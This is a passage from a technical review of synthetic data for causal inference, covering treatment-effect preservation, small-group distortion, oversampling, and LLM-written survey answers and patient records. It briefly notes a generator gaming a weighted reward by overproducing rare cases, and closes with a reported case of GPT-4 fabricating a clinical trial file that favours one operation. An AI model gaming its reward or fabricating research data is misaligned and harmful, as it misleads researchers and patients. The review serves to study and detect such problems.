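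A related experiment in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* shows how much the results depend on the outcome model. To balance the treatments, the program added synthetic counterparts for patients with extreme propensities to a real file of 200 patients. The mean squared error of IPW fell from 0.0082 to 0.0010 when the outcome model had additional information, but rose to 0.0197 when the model learned only from the same 200 patients. This fits the doubts of Kulynych and colleagues about generators that learn only from existing data.

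Assigning treatment by coin flip also makes the data look more informative than they are. If doctors treat 5% of patients, the standard error of the effect is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they treated half, assuming outcomes vary equally in both groups. An analyst of a coin-flip file of the same size would report the smaller standard error, although the real file had few treated patients. The analyst's confidence interval would have to be 150% wider, rather than the 41% wider given by the factor √(1 + m/n).

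Both positions are reasonable for their intended uses. The case for the coin flip applies only when the ATE is the goal, and the hybrid method can also assign treatment using the estimated propensity. Amad and colleagues want to release files to users with various goals, including people who study the propensity. A developer who doesn't know the users' plans should keep the real treatment decisions, since an analyst can adjust for them when estimating the ATE but can't recover them from a coin-flip file.

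### STEAM and its three requirements

Amad and colleagues split the joint distribution of the characteristics X, the treatment A and the outcome Y into three factors:

P(X, A, Y) = P(X) · P(A | X) · P(Y | A, X)

A synthetic file should preserve the mix of patients, the way doctors choose treatments, and the way outcomes arise. The STEAM generator, in effect the hybrid method without the coin flip, has a model for each. Any ordinary generator can produce the patient characteristics, a classifier assigns the treatment, and an outcome model fills in the result. If the data come from a trial with known treatment probabilities, the developer uses those instead of the classifier.

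They also propose separate scores, because scores for the whole table become less sensitive as the number of characteristics grows. They prove that, under the commonly used Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ratio of two generators' scores approaches 1 as characteristics are added, even if one generator has a much worse outcome model. The proof assumes that each added characteristic contributes some error of its own.

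In an experiment with just ten characteristics, four synthetic files differed only in the model that produced the outcomes. The Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions, was 0.002 for all four files, but their true errors in the CATE ranged from 0.525 to 1.279. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, which compares distributions one column at a time, was best for the file with the largest error.

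The new scores work as follows:

- For the characteristics, precision measures how well synthetic people fall within the typical regions of the real data, and recall measures how well the synthetic data cover the real people.
- For the treatment, one classifier learns the propensity from the real file and another from the synthetic file. The score compares their probabilities for the same people, and 1 is perfect.
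- For the outcome, four types of CATE model learn from each file. The score is the typical difference between the effects they estimate for the same people, so 0 is perfect.

Amad and colleagues added STEAM to five generators on three medical data sets. The table shows the generator they listed first for each data set. ACIC is a competition data set with 58 real characteristics and simulated outcomes.

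| Data set | Generator | Treatment score, alone | Treatment score, STEAM | CATE difference, alone | CATE difference, STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTG 175 | TVAE | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| IHDP | CTGAN | 0.888 | 0.928 | 2.521 | 1.709 |
| ACIC | TVAE | 0.929 | 0.972 | 4.223 | 2.422 |

The CATE difference fell for all 15 combinations of generator and data set, while precision and recall for the characteristics mostly stayed about the same. So this form of tuning didn't damage correlations the way the penalty did, though these scores don't directly test correlations.

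To find out which part of STEAM mattered, the researchers let the generator produce characteristics and treatment together and modelled only the outcome separately. The CATE difference was then 0.475 on ACTG 175, 2.140 on IHDP and 2.447 on ACIC. On two of the three data sets, the separate outcome model accounted for all or nearly all of the CATE gain, as expected from the argument for hybrid generation. The separate treatment model mattered more for preserving treatment decisions.

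STEAM does have a drawback under a privacy limit, because its three models have to share the privacy budget. The researchers gave each model a third. They used AIM to model the characteristics and compared the result with AIM alone at the same total budget, for ε from 0.25 to 15. STEAM preserved the CATE better at every level, but AIM alone preserved the characteristics better at most levels. A user who wanted only a description of the patients would usually have been better off with the file not tuned to the treatment effect.

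### A correct average with wrong individual effects

The earlier figure of 25 points for the hospital's drug hides a pattern that appears when patients are also separated by sex. Here is the effect in each group, next to an invented generator that gives everyone the average:

| Patients | Real effect | Synthetic effect |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 65 | 0 points | 25 points |
| Men under 65 | 50 points | 25 points |
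| Women 65 or over | 50 points | 25 points |
| Men 65 or over | 0 points | 25 points |
| All (ATE) | 25 points | 25 points |

The ATE is exact and the CATE is wrong for every patient. A doctor who relied on the synthetic file would give the drug to half the patients for no benefit. In general,

average squared error in the CATE = (error in the ATE)² + variance of the CATE errors

and tuning to the ATE reduces only the first term. Amad and colleagues warn that a file can have the correct ATE and arbitrarily wrong CATEs, whereas correct CATEs for all patients, in the right mix, guarantee a correct ATE.

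Tao and colleagues could have measured this. In one of their simulations, the treatment raised the outcome by 3 in half of the population and by 0.1 in the other half. They report that the penalty reduced the error in the average effect of 1.55, but not how it affected the estimates for each half. The results reported for the hybrid generation experiments also cover only the ATE, even though most of the simulated effects varied between patients. *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure* (2026), which cuts the links between the treatment and its causes before generating data, likewise uses the ATE to measure how well treatment effects are preserved.

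STEAM's results are therefore the main evidence on the CATE, but they have limits. The score compares models trained on synthetic data with models trained on real data, and the models trained on real data may be wrong. The score did rank the four files correctly in the outcome experiment, where the true effects were known. As with CausalPFN, the data generator and the score also partly overlap. STEAM's outcome model in these experiments was an S-learner, a single model with the treatment as one of its inputs, and S-learners are also one of the four types of model used in the score. Amad and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may favour analysts whose models resemble the one that produced the outcomes, and they average over four types to reduce this bias.

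The error in the CATE also depends heavily on the choice of outcome model. In the experiment with four files, the file from an S-learner had by far the largest error, 1.279, and the file from separate models for treated and untreated patients had the smallest, 0.525. An S-learner uses a single model, which can give little weight to the drug among many inputs and so shrink its effect. Giving the outcome its own model therefore does not by itself preserve the differences in treatment effect between patients.

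## What tuning does to small groups

A generator that ignores the difference between two groups gives both of them the overall average, which lies closer to the larger group. If a small group makes up a share s of the file and differs from everyone else by D, this average is off by (1 − s) · D for the small group and by s · D for everyone else. At a share of 10%, the small group's error is nine times as large as the error for everyone else.

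### Size, average outcome and treatment effect

A synthetic file can misstate how large a small group is, how its members fare on average, or how much their response to a treatment differs from other people's. Each error can occur without the others. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 people, a minority of 100 responds unusually well to a drug. Half of the minority and half of the other 900 people receive it. The 900 recover 55% of the time without the drug and 65% with it. The table describes the minority in the real file and in three invented synthetic files.

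| File | Share of all people | Recovery, untreated | Recovery, treated | Average recovery | Drug effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10% | 35% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |
| Wrong size | 50% | 35% | 65% | 50% | 30 points |
| Wrong average | 10% | 20% | 50% | 35% | 30 points |
| Wrong effect | 10% | 45% | 55% | 50% | 10 points |

In the file with the wrong minority size, the drug raises recovery by 20 points overall, compared with 12 in the real file, although every figure within the minority is right. In the last file, the overall effect is 10 points, which is close to the real figure, but the minority no longer responds differently from everyone else.

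A sample can also match the population mean and be wrong for every subgroup if the errors offset, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out. The corrected blood pressure file was an example.

In the real data on these 1,000 people, the standard error is about 1 percentage point for the minority's share, 5 for its average recovery, and 10 for the gap between its drug effect and everyone else's. A developer can easily get the minority's share right, but the trial gives just a rough estimate of the gap in effects, which is only 20 points.

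### Why small groups lose first

Most generators learn by reducing an average loss over all records, and a small group, such as people taking a rarely used drug, has little influence on that average. If a group's mean outcome differs from everyone else's by one standard deviation, ignoring the difference raises the average squared error by 25% when the group makes up half the records and by 2% when it makes up 2% of them.

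Small groups also offer few records to learn from. The mean of 20 records has a standard error of 22% of a standard deviation, compared with 2.2% for 2,000 records. A flexible generator may copy the few records it has. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), attacks on synthetic data succeed mainly where the generator has overfitted locally, which happens disproportionately in underrepresented subgroups.

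Privacy noise adds a third disadvantage, because a small count receives as much of it as a large one. At ε = 0.1, the effect on two groups is:

| | Group of 20 | Group of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average noise | 10 | 10 |
| Average noise relative to the count | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the noise exceeds half the count | 37% | practically 0 |
| Chance that the noisy count is below zero | 7% | practically 0 |

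### Opposite effects on group size

The early evidence on these unequal effects comes from *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022; first posted in 2021), which compares three private generators. PrivBayes fits a network of small tables with Laplace noise. DP-WGAN is a GAN that adds noise to its discriminator's training updates. PATE-GAN trains several discriminators on separate parts of the real data and adds noise to their votes.

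The data were census records with income, Texas hospital discharges, customers' purchases and images of handwritten digits. For the census and hospital data, the researchers varied ε from 0.01 to 100 and also ran the experiment without privacy. In each setting they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic files from each.

As the privacy limit tightened, PrivBayes made small groups larger and PATE-GAN generally made them smaller. The paper's title names these effects after Robin Hood, who gave to the poor, and the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have much receive more. DP-WGAN roughly preserved the sizes of the male and female groups when ε was above 0.1. PATE-GAN hardly generated the smaller sex when its share was below 10% in the census file or below 25% in the hospital file, except at ε = 0.01.

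Ganev and colleagues suggest that PrivBayes enlarges small groups because it replaces negative noisy counts with zero. On average, this adds

(b/2) · e^(−c/b)

people to a cell with c real people, where b is the average size of the noise. Suppose a table divides each group into 50 cells and b is 10. A group of 20 people, each in a different cell, grows to about 260 on average, while a group of 2,000 spread evenly over its 50 cells grows to about 2,005. The small group's share rises from 1% to more than 11%, and most of its new members are products of noise.

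This explains why groups that grew in the synthetic data were not represented better. Classifiers trained on the synthetic files lost more accuracy on small groups, or lost it more erratically, whether those groups had grown or shrunk. Noise was not the only cause. When the researchers cut the number of 8s among the digits to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced no 8s at all, even without privacy.

PATE-GAN also introduced a false relationship. In one experiment, the researchers first gave men and women the same chance of the outcome, so sex had no link to income or to a long hospital stay. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's files contained such a link, so someone studying pay gaps in the synthetic census file would have found one that the researchers had removed.

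*Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) found that three of four private generators often reduced the share of the smallest combination of group and outcome. Classifiers trained on data from those three generators tended to have more unequal error rates between groups. The fourth generator, MST, which links columns through a tree of pair tables, kept the share almost exactly the same.

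### Losses in groups of thousands

A newer study of MST shows that synthetic data can get a group's share right and still poorly reproduce the relationships between variables within that group. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, trained private generators on about 390,000 records from a US census survey, with roughly ten times as many white as black people. The table shows the pair error within each group, in percent.

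| Generator | White men, one model | Black men, one model | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.86 | 8.60 | 2.57 | 8.12 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | 1.95 | 8.22 | 1.41 | 4.44 |
| AIM without noise | 3.17 | 12.03 | 1.55 | 2.98 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 7.57 | 16.05 | 4.84 | 7.80 |

Privacy noise can't be the main explanation for the gap, because the file contained more than 30,000 black people and the gap remained when the researchers removed the noise. In simulations, a group did worse if it was small or if the relationships in its data were too complex for the generator. A group with both disadvantages did worse under noise-free AIM than one that was only small. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had chosen links between columns that suited the majority.

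Fitting a separate model to each group prevents this. It uses no extra privacy budget, because each person belongs to only one group, but each model has fewer records to learn from. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) had already tested it on census data in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*. At ε = 1 and above, classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost at most about two percentage points of accuracy overall. Separate models reduced errors within groups, although for AIM the benefit depended on the privacy level and the measure.

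Their method relies on good outside estimates of group sizes, which may not exist for the patients of a particular hospital. Andrey and colleagues instead use 1% of ε to count the groups. At ε = 1, each count is then off by 100 people on average, which matters little for a group of 30,000 but makes the count useless for a group of 20.

Separate models can also improve one analysis and worsen another. With MST at ε = 10, they halved the pair error for black men. But training an income classifier on synthetic instead of real data lowered its AUROC on black men by 0.16, compared with 0.08 without separate models. With AIM at the same ε, separate models improved both the pair tables and the classifier.

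### Adding cases of a rare condition

The most popular way to handle rare cases is to make more of them. SMOTE, published in 2002, takes a real case, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the other cases, and places a new record at a random point between the two. Developers often repeat this until there are as many cases as non-cases.

Take 10,000 people, of whom 400 have undiagnosed diabetes. Obesity affects 70% of the cases and 30% of the others. To balance the file, the developer adds 9,200 artificial cases. Even if these have exactly the right obesity rate, the file changes as follows:

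| | Real file | Balanced file |
|---|---|---|
| Share with diabetes | 4% | 50% |
| Share with obesity | 32% | 50% |
| Diabetes among obese people | 9% | 70% |
| Diabetes among other people | 2% | 30% |
| Correlation between obesity and diabetes | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Odds ratio | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Anyone who counts cases in the balanced file will overstate how common diabetes is by a factor of more than 12. A classifier trained on the file would also lead to overestimates. If a health department applied it to a town with the same obesity rate as the real file and averaged the predicted risks, it would estimate that 43% of residents have undiagnosed diabetes.

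The odds ratio stays correct because balancing multiplies everyone's odds of being a case, p/(1 − p), by the same factor, here 24. The order of people's risks doesn't change either, so the AUROC doesn't show that the predicted risks are wrong. Dividing the predicted odds by 24 recovers the true risks, but a recipient of the balanced file can't work out that factor without knowing the real prevalence.

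Clinical data show the same pattern. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) retrained risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, using three methods to balance the classes. The AUROC changed little, but the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) generally got worse, by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method.

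One data set contained 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes. With one type of model, the results were:

| Training data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 |
| Duplicated cases | 0.83 | 0.162 |
| Discarded non-cases | 0.83 | 0.184 |

Giving everyone the same 4% risk would produce a Brier score of 0.038, better than all three balanced versions. After duplication, the predicted odds were roughly 26 times too high, close to the factor of 24 expected from the arithmetic. With SMOTE they were about six times too high, perhaps because the model could partly distinguish interpolated cases from real people. For cardiovascular deaths, however, where the original model was already badly calibrated, SMOTE improved the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.176.

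In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) found 14 studies that compared calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, with and without oversampling. Nine found worse calibration with oversampling, four found no harm and one had mixed results. Only two of the 110 applications they examined in full assessed calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) recommends recalibrating whenever probabilities are used to make decisions, but a 2025 simulation study that Intharah and colleagues summarise found that recalibration could not always repair the damage.

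Oversampling does help with some goals. It raises the share of rare cases that a weak classifier detects at its default cut-off, although in Intharah and colleagues' benchmark a cut-off tuned on the original data gave a better balance between detecting cases and avoiding false alarms. Four of five studies that compared disparities between demographic groups reported smaller ones after oversampling. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead discarded real records until every combination of group and outcome was equally common, and then trained the private generators. The resulting classifiers were also fairer and hardly less accurate, but the smallest combination's share had moved towards 25%, so the files no longer showed how large it was.

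SMOTE also creates a privacy risk for the rare cases. Every artificial record lies on a line between two real ones, so an attacker can look for real records where several such lines meet. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that recovers 85% of the real minority records on average, without false positives.

### Rewarding rare records

A reward can build the preference for rare cases into the generator. Ilaty, Shirazi and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO-TAB*, fine-tune GPT-2 on medical records and then train it with four discriminators, which score single tokens, single column values, pairs of strongly associated columns and whole records. The reward R is a weighted sum of the scores. For a record of class y, the program multiplies R by

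W = 1 + α · max(0, ln(N / (N_y · K)))

where N is the number of real records, N_y the number in class y, K the number of classes, and α a setting. If one record in ten is a case and α is 1, a synthetic case earns 2.6 times the reward of an equally realistic non-case.

A generator can exploit such a reward by writing "diabetes: yes" more often. Ilaty and colleagues take four precautions against exploitation in general:

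- A penalty, with strength β, keeps the generator close to the pretrained model.
- Four discriminators are harder to fool than one.
- The generator receives its reward for a complete record, so a plausible fragment earns nothing by itself.
- The discriminators keep training on new real and synthetic records, so a trick that works once may soon stop working.

None of these directly controls how many rare cases the generator produces. If training reached the ideal balance between reward and penalty, and every record had the same raw reward R, the odds of a case would be multiplied by e^((W − 1) · R/β). With R and β both at 0.5, that factor is 5, and the share of cases rises from 10% to 36%. These values are invented, but the direction of the change follows from the formula. The discriminators may partly limit this increase, since an excess of cases makes synthetic records easier to recognise.

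Ilaty and colleagues report classification scores and average distances between columns, but not the share of rare cases in the synthetic files or the calibration of models trained on them. The average TSTR score was 89.8% of the full system's without balancing, 92.4% with SMOTE and 97.8% with class weights, which make errors on rare cases count more. The weighted reward therefore improved the score by only about 2% over class weights, a much simpler method. On a diabetes file of 100,000 records, a tenth of them cases, DISCO-TAB scored 0.865, behind six of its seven competitors.

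DISCO-TAB's best results warrant caution. On 299 heart failure patients, classifiers trained on its output scored a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.877 for the best competitor. But in a separate test of novelty, only 23% of its records lay beyond a set distance from every real patient. Ilaty and colleagues interpret the low share as closeness to the true distribution. However, if the generator had trained on the test patients, near-copies of them would also produce a perfect score.

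A developer who wants rare cases from such a generator can still correct their prevalence after training, by discarding surplus cases until the class has its real share or by releasing the full file with a weight for each record. Either method corrects the group's size, but if the generator gave its rare patients the wrong recovery rate or drug response, those errors remain.

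## Survey answers and patient records written by language models

Every generator described so far was trained on the records it imitates. A general-purpose language model can write survey answers or patient files from a description in words, without training on those records. Tuning then consists mostly of choosing the model, the wording of the request, the examples and even the number of people the model writes about at once.

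### Answering as a described person

Researchers call survey answers written by language models silicon samples. They describe a person's characteristics in a prompt, ask the model for that person's answers, and repeat this for everyone in the sample. (Developers simulate users in tests of AI agents in much the same way.) *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes one such prompt. It describes a conservative South Korean man of 61 with two or three years of college, who is very worried about COVID-19 and hears about it from television and the people around him. The model must rate each of 36 claims about the pandemic as this man would, from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate", or mark it as one he has not seen.

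Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, point out that data written by language models differ from older kinds of synthetic data. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, not to resemble a particular data set, and often there is no original file to compare the output with.

Early results looked good. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Study and in 2023 reported correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 for the synthetic answers, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents from the same study and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but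 the answers varied too little, and regression coefficients often differed significantly from those in the real data. About 32% of the coefficients that differed significantly had the opposite sign.

When synthetic survey answers vary too little, they include too few extreme values even if their average is right, as with the hybrid method's blood pressure readings. An analyst counting a group's warm supporters would therefore miss many of them.

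### What the researcher can choose

Someone who makes a silicon sample has to settle several things:

- the model, and its temperature, which sets how much chance enters each answer
- the form of the prompt, such as an interview, a short biography or a list of facts
- the personal characteristics it includes
- any examples of real people with their real answers
- how many questions, and how many people, each request covers

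Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. The first test simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring the belief that people get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. It used 252 combinations of model, randomness or reasoning setting, personal information supplied and grouping of questions.

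In the real data the two scales had a correlation of 0.26. In the synthetic data it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The average over all combinations was 0.21, which is close, but researchers usually run only one. The most accurate combination used GPT-3.5 with extensive personal information and one question per request. Changing nothing but its temperature gave these results:

| Temperature | Correlation between the scales |
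|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |
| Real people | 0.26 |

Some of this is chance. With 85 people, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.1, and when Cummins split the real people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The median synthetic sample was off by a similar amount, 0.26. But chance can't produce a range from −0.40 to 0.78, and Cummins found the same range among combinations with a temperature of zero, where randomness is smallest.

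Tuning the choices against real answers did not fix the problem in Cummins's test. Cummins tuned them on half of the 85 people, and the best combination gave a correlation of 0.169 for that half, where the real correlation was 0.165. For the other half, the same combination gave −0.02, where the real correlation was 0.357.

Tuning generalized better in a second test with more people. Cummins took 500 respondents to the 2016 election study, had models predict each of 11 answers from the person's other answers, and compared the associations between every pair of predicted answers with those in the real answers. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the combination. A combination chosen on half of the respondents scored 0.877 on that half and 0.804 on the other.

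A large enough human sample can identify good settings for one analysis, but those settings may be bad for the next. GPT-3.5 with full personal information and a temperature of 1.5 did best on the election study, but the same settings did worse than roughly three quarters of the alternatives on the correlation between the two psychological scales. Even within the first test, settings that ranked people better on the just-world scale tended to have larger errors in the correlation. Cummins used models released up to 2025 and found no advantage for the newer ones.

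### Ten people in one request

Asking a language model to simulate many people at once saves time and money, and some published studies have requested 30 to 50 respondents together. The model writes its output in order, with everything it has already written as context, so the first person's answers can influence the tenth's. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) tested whether this matters.

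The main experiment used 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Each prompt contained ten background characteristics per person and three examples of other people with their real answers. The model supplied 19 numbers for each person, including trust in institutions, happiness, income and age. Robinson had each of two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, answer the same profiles one per request and ten per request. Only the random seeds also differed, and the comparison was run three times on each model. The table shows averages over the 171 correlations between pairs of answers within countries.

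| Source of the answers | Average error in correlations | Average size of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 0.193 |
| Qwen, one person per request | 0.183 | 0.360 |
| Qwen, ten people per request | 0.278 | 0.459 |
| Llama, one person per request | 0.187 | 0.355 |
| Llama, ten people per request | 0.415 | 0.596 |

Grouping ten people raised the error by 48–58% for Qwen and 114–127% for Llama. Most of the extra error came from exaggerated correlations, with answers that are weakly correlated in real people becoming strongly correlated in synthetic ones. The ranking of the correlations from weakest to strongest still agreed well with the real ranking.

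The error with one person per request is also large. The real correlations have an average size of 0.193, so assuming that no two answers were related would give an average error of 0.193, hardly worse than that of the better synthetic files. The synthetic files contain information about which relationships are stronger, but the strengths are inaccurate.

Unlike the correlations, the distributions of single answers were closer to the real ones with ten-person requests. This was true in all six combinations of model and data that Robinson checked, which also covered American health and income surveys. For Qwen on the European data, the error fell from 0.127 to 0.115. A researcher who chose the request size by comparing distributions would therefore have picked the files with the worse correlations.

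Regression coefficients went in both directions. Robinson used Qwen's answers to predict trust in the police from income, happiness, satisfaction with democracy and age:

| Coefficient | Real people | One per request | Ten per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with democracy | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.593 |
| Happiness | 0.154 | 0.230 | 0.169 |

Grouping made the estimate for democracy much worse and the estimate for happiness better.

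The pattern was similar in the health survey but less certain in the income survey, where too many of the ten-person requests returned invalid answers and the direction of the effect varied for Llama.

### Changing the earlier answers

A second experiment showed that earlier answers can change the relationships between variables in later ones. Robinson gave the model ten profiles that were identical except for their ID numbers, along with finished answers for the first nine people. These answers included each person's body mass index (20, 22 and so on up to 36) and minutes spent sitting per day (from 120 to 600). The versions used the same 18 numbers, but heavier people sat longer in one and less in another. The model wrote answers only for the tenth person.

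Robinson repeated this with the nine people in 18 different orders, with three random seeds for each order, and then calculated the correlation using only the tenth person from each run. A parallel test used trust in parliament and trust in the judiciary.

| Model and variables | Earlier answers paired positively | Earlier answers paired negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, body mass and sitting | 0.963 | −0.670 |
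| Qwen, two kinds of trust | 0.985 | −0.647 |
| Llama, body mass and sitting | 0.837 | −0.329 |
| Llama, two kinds of trust | 0.725 | 0.041 |

Whether heavier people sat more or less in the generated data thus depended on the nine invented records that came before. In ordinary use the model writes those earlier records itself, so an accidental pattern among the first few people can spread through the rest of the batch. The experiment does not show how the pattern spreads. The model may copy the relationship between weight and sitting, or it may continue each column's run of numbers separately.

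Robinson also let Qwen write the earlier people's answers and then hid them while it wrote the next person's. For the tenth person in the health survey, hiding them cut the correlation error from 0.367 to 0.197. The error fell even for the second person, from 0.324 to 0.213, although one earlier person's answers can't show a correlation to copy. The distributions of single answers became 8–11% less accurate.

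### Correcting the correlations

If grouping exaggerates relationships, a developer might weaken them afterwards. Robinson tried this by adjusting the correlations in ten-person files towards those in one-person files, without using any human answers. The regression error below is the average error, in standardized units, in the coefficients of one fixed regression per survey. The income survey's regression predicts wages from weekly hours and weeks worked.

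| Survey and model | Correlation error, before | Correlation error, after | Regression error, before | Regression error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European, Qwen | 0.286 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.058 |
| European, Llama | 0.417 | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| Health, Qwen | 0.396 | 0.212 | 0.157 | 0.115 |
| Health, Llama | 0.517 | 0.204 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Income, Qwen | 0.226 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.124 |
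| Income, Llama | 0.252 | 0.130 | 0.249 | 0.354 |

In all six cases, the correlations improved and the distributions of single answers got worse. Regressions improved in three cases, stayed the same in one and got worse in two. In the fifth row, the regression error almost quadrupled even though the correlation error fell by two thirds.

This can happen because a regression coefficient depends on several correlations at once, and their errors can cancel. Suppose that hours and weeks worked each have a correlation of 0.4 with wages and 0.2 with each other. If all three variables have the same spread, each regression coefficient is 0.4/(1 + 0.2) = 0.33. A synthetic file that exaggerates these correlations to 0.6 and 0.8, respectively, gives the same coefficients, since 0.6/(1 + 0.8) is also 0.33. Halving all the correlations in that file reduces their average error from 0.33 to 0.13, but it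 makes the coefficients wrong, at 0.3/(1 + 0.4) = 0.21.

Much of the improvement also required little knowledge of the real pattern. Multiplying every correlation by one common factor achieved 93–101% of the reduction in error. In the health survey, the corrected files still had larger errors (0.212 and 0.204) than assuming no relationships at all would give (0.160). Robinson calls the corrections exploratory, uses them to test what a better correlation score implies, and finds that it implies little about the next regression.

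### Training on human answers

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on real answers, and can make some quantities considerably more accurate. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,362 survey questions and the answers that various subgroups gave to them. This narrowed the gap between predicted and real distributions of answers by up to 46%, and the models also did well on unseen surveys and subgroups. The training target was how a group answers a single question, so matching it doesn't guarantee that the same simulated people give the right combination of answers to two questions. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports similar gains from fine-tuning on answers by country, but the predictions still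 varied less between countries than the real answers did.

Choi and colleagues also checked relationships. They trained on only 74 of the 1,466 people in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 claims and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392. Their main outcome was discernment, a person's average rating of 18 true claims minus their average rating of 18 false ones. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B, one that writes its answer as text and one with an added layer that picks one of the five permitted answers.

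| Method | Agreement with real correlations (1 is perfect) | Distance from real distribution (0 is perfect) | Correlation between real and simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, one claim per request | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, picks an answer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The first column compares how 12 characteristics, such as age and skepticism, correlate with discernment in the real and simulated data. The better fine-tuned version clearly improved the distribution, but its lead over prompting in the other two columns is within the margin of error, and it exaggerated the correlations by 28% on average. At a correlation of 0.37, the simulated answers account for only about 14% of the differences in discernment between real people. Fine-tuning the same model on the same 74 people did worse than prompting when the model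 wrote its answers as text, so whether the tuning helped depended on a technical detail that few readers of a survey report would notice.

The good overall agreement also concealed a weak subgroup. Agreement with the real correlations was 0.85 for everyone but 0.40 among the 215 conservatives, though the interval around the lower figure is wide (0.00 to 0.65). Someone using the file to find out which conservatives believe false claims could easily target the wrong people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a similar result. The strongest simulated poll the firm could build recovered overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but mostly failed on other questions and in tables by subgroup. Verasight conducts surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

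### Patient records from summary statistics

A hospital that can't share its patient records may still be allowed to share averages, which a language model can use to generate synthetic records. The averages then serve as the target analysis. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* found that GPT-4o's records of surgical patients aligned closely with real ones once the prompt included descriptive statistics.

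In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested how language models fill in what a prompt leaves out. They gave three models summary statistics on 12 variables for 1,000 Japanese patients with hip fractures, but no correlations, and asked for 1,000 patients with clinically plausible relationships. The last row shows how well a regression fitted to each dataset explained the variation in real patients' ability to manage daily activities at discharge.

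| | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in means (standard deviations) | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average error in correlations | – | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Correlation of amount of rehabilitation with length of stay | 0.729 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.837 |
| Variation explained in real patients | 26% | 17% | −8% | 15% |

Gemini reproduced the supplied averages almost perfectly. GPT reproduced them least accurately but did slightly better than the other models on correlations. The negative figure for Claude means that the regression predicted scores less accurately than giving every patient the average score would.

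In Claude's file, patients who received more rehabilitation did much better at discharge, with a standardized coefficient of 0.487, compared with 0.007 in the real data. The regression explained 63% of the variation among Claude's synthetic patients, so a check within the file would have been reassuring. Momosaki and colleagues generated only one file per model, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They suggest using such files to write and test analysis code before getting access to the real records, and advise against using them to estimate effects.

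### A trial written to support a conclusion

In these studies, researchers wanted the data to match reality, but a request can also specify a false result. *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2024) describes a demonstration that the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in 2023. They asked GPT-4, combined with a data analysis tool, for data from a trial comparing two corneal transplant operations for keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. The model produced data for 300 patients that favoured one operation. In 2010, a real trial of 77 patients had found that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

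The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, examined the file at the request of the journal *Nature*. Some patients' names did not fit their sex, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. Patients' eye test results from before the operation also did not correlate with their results afterward.

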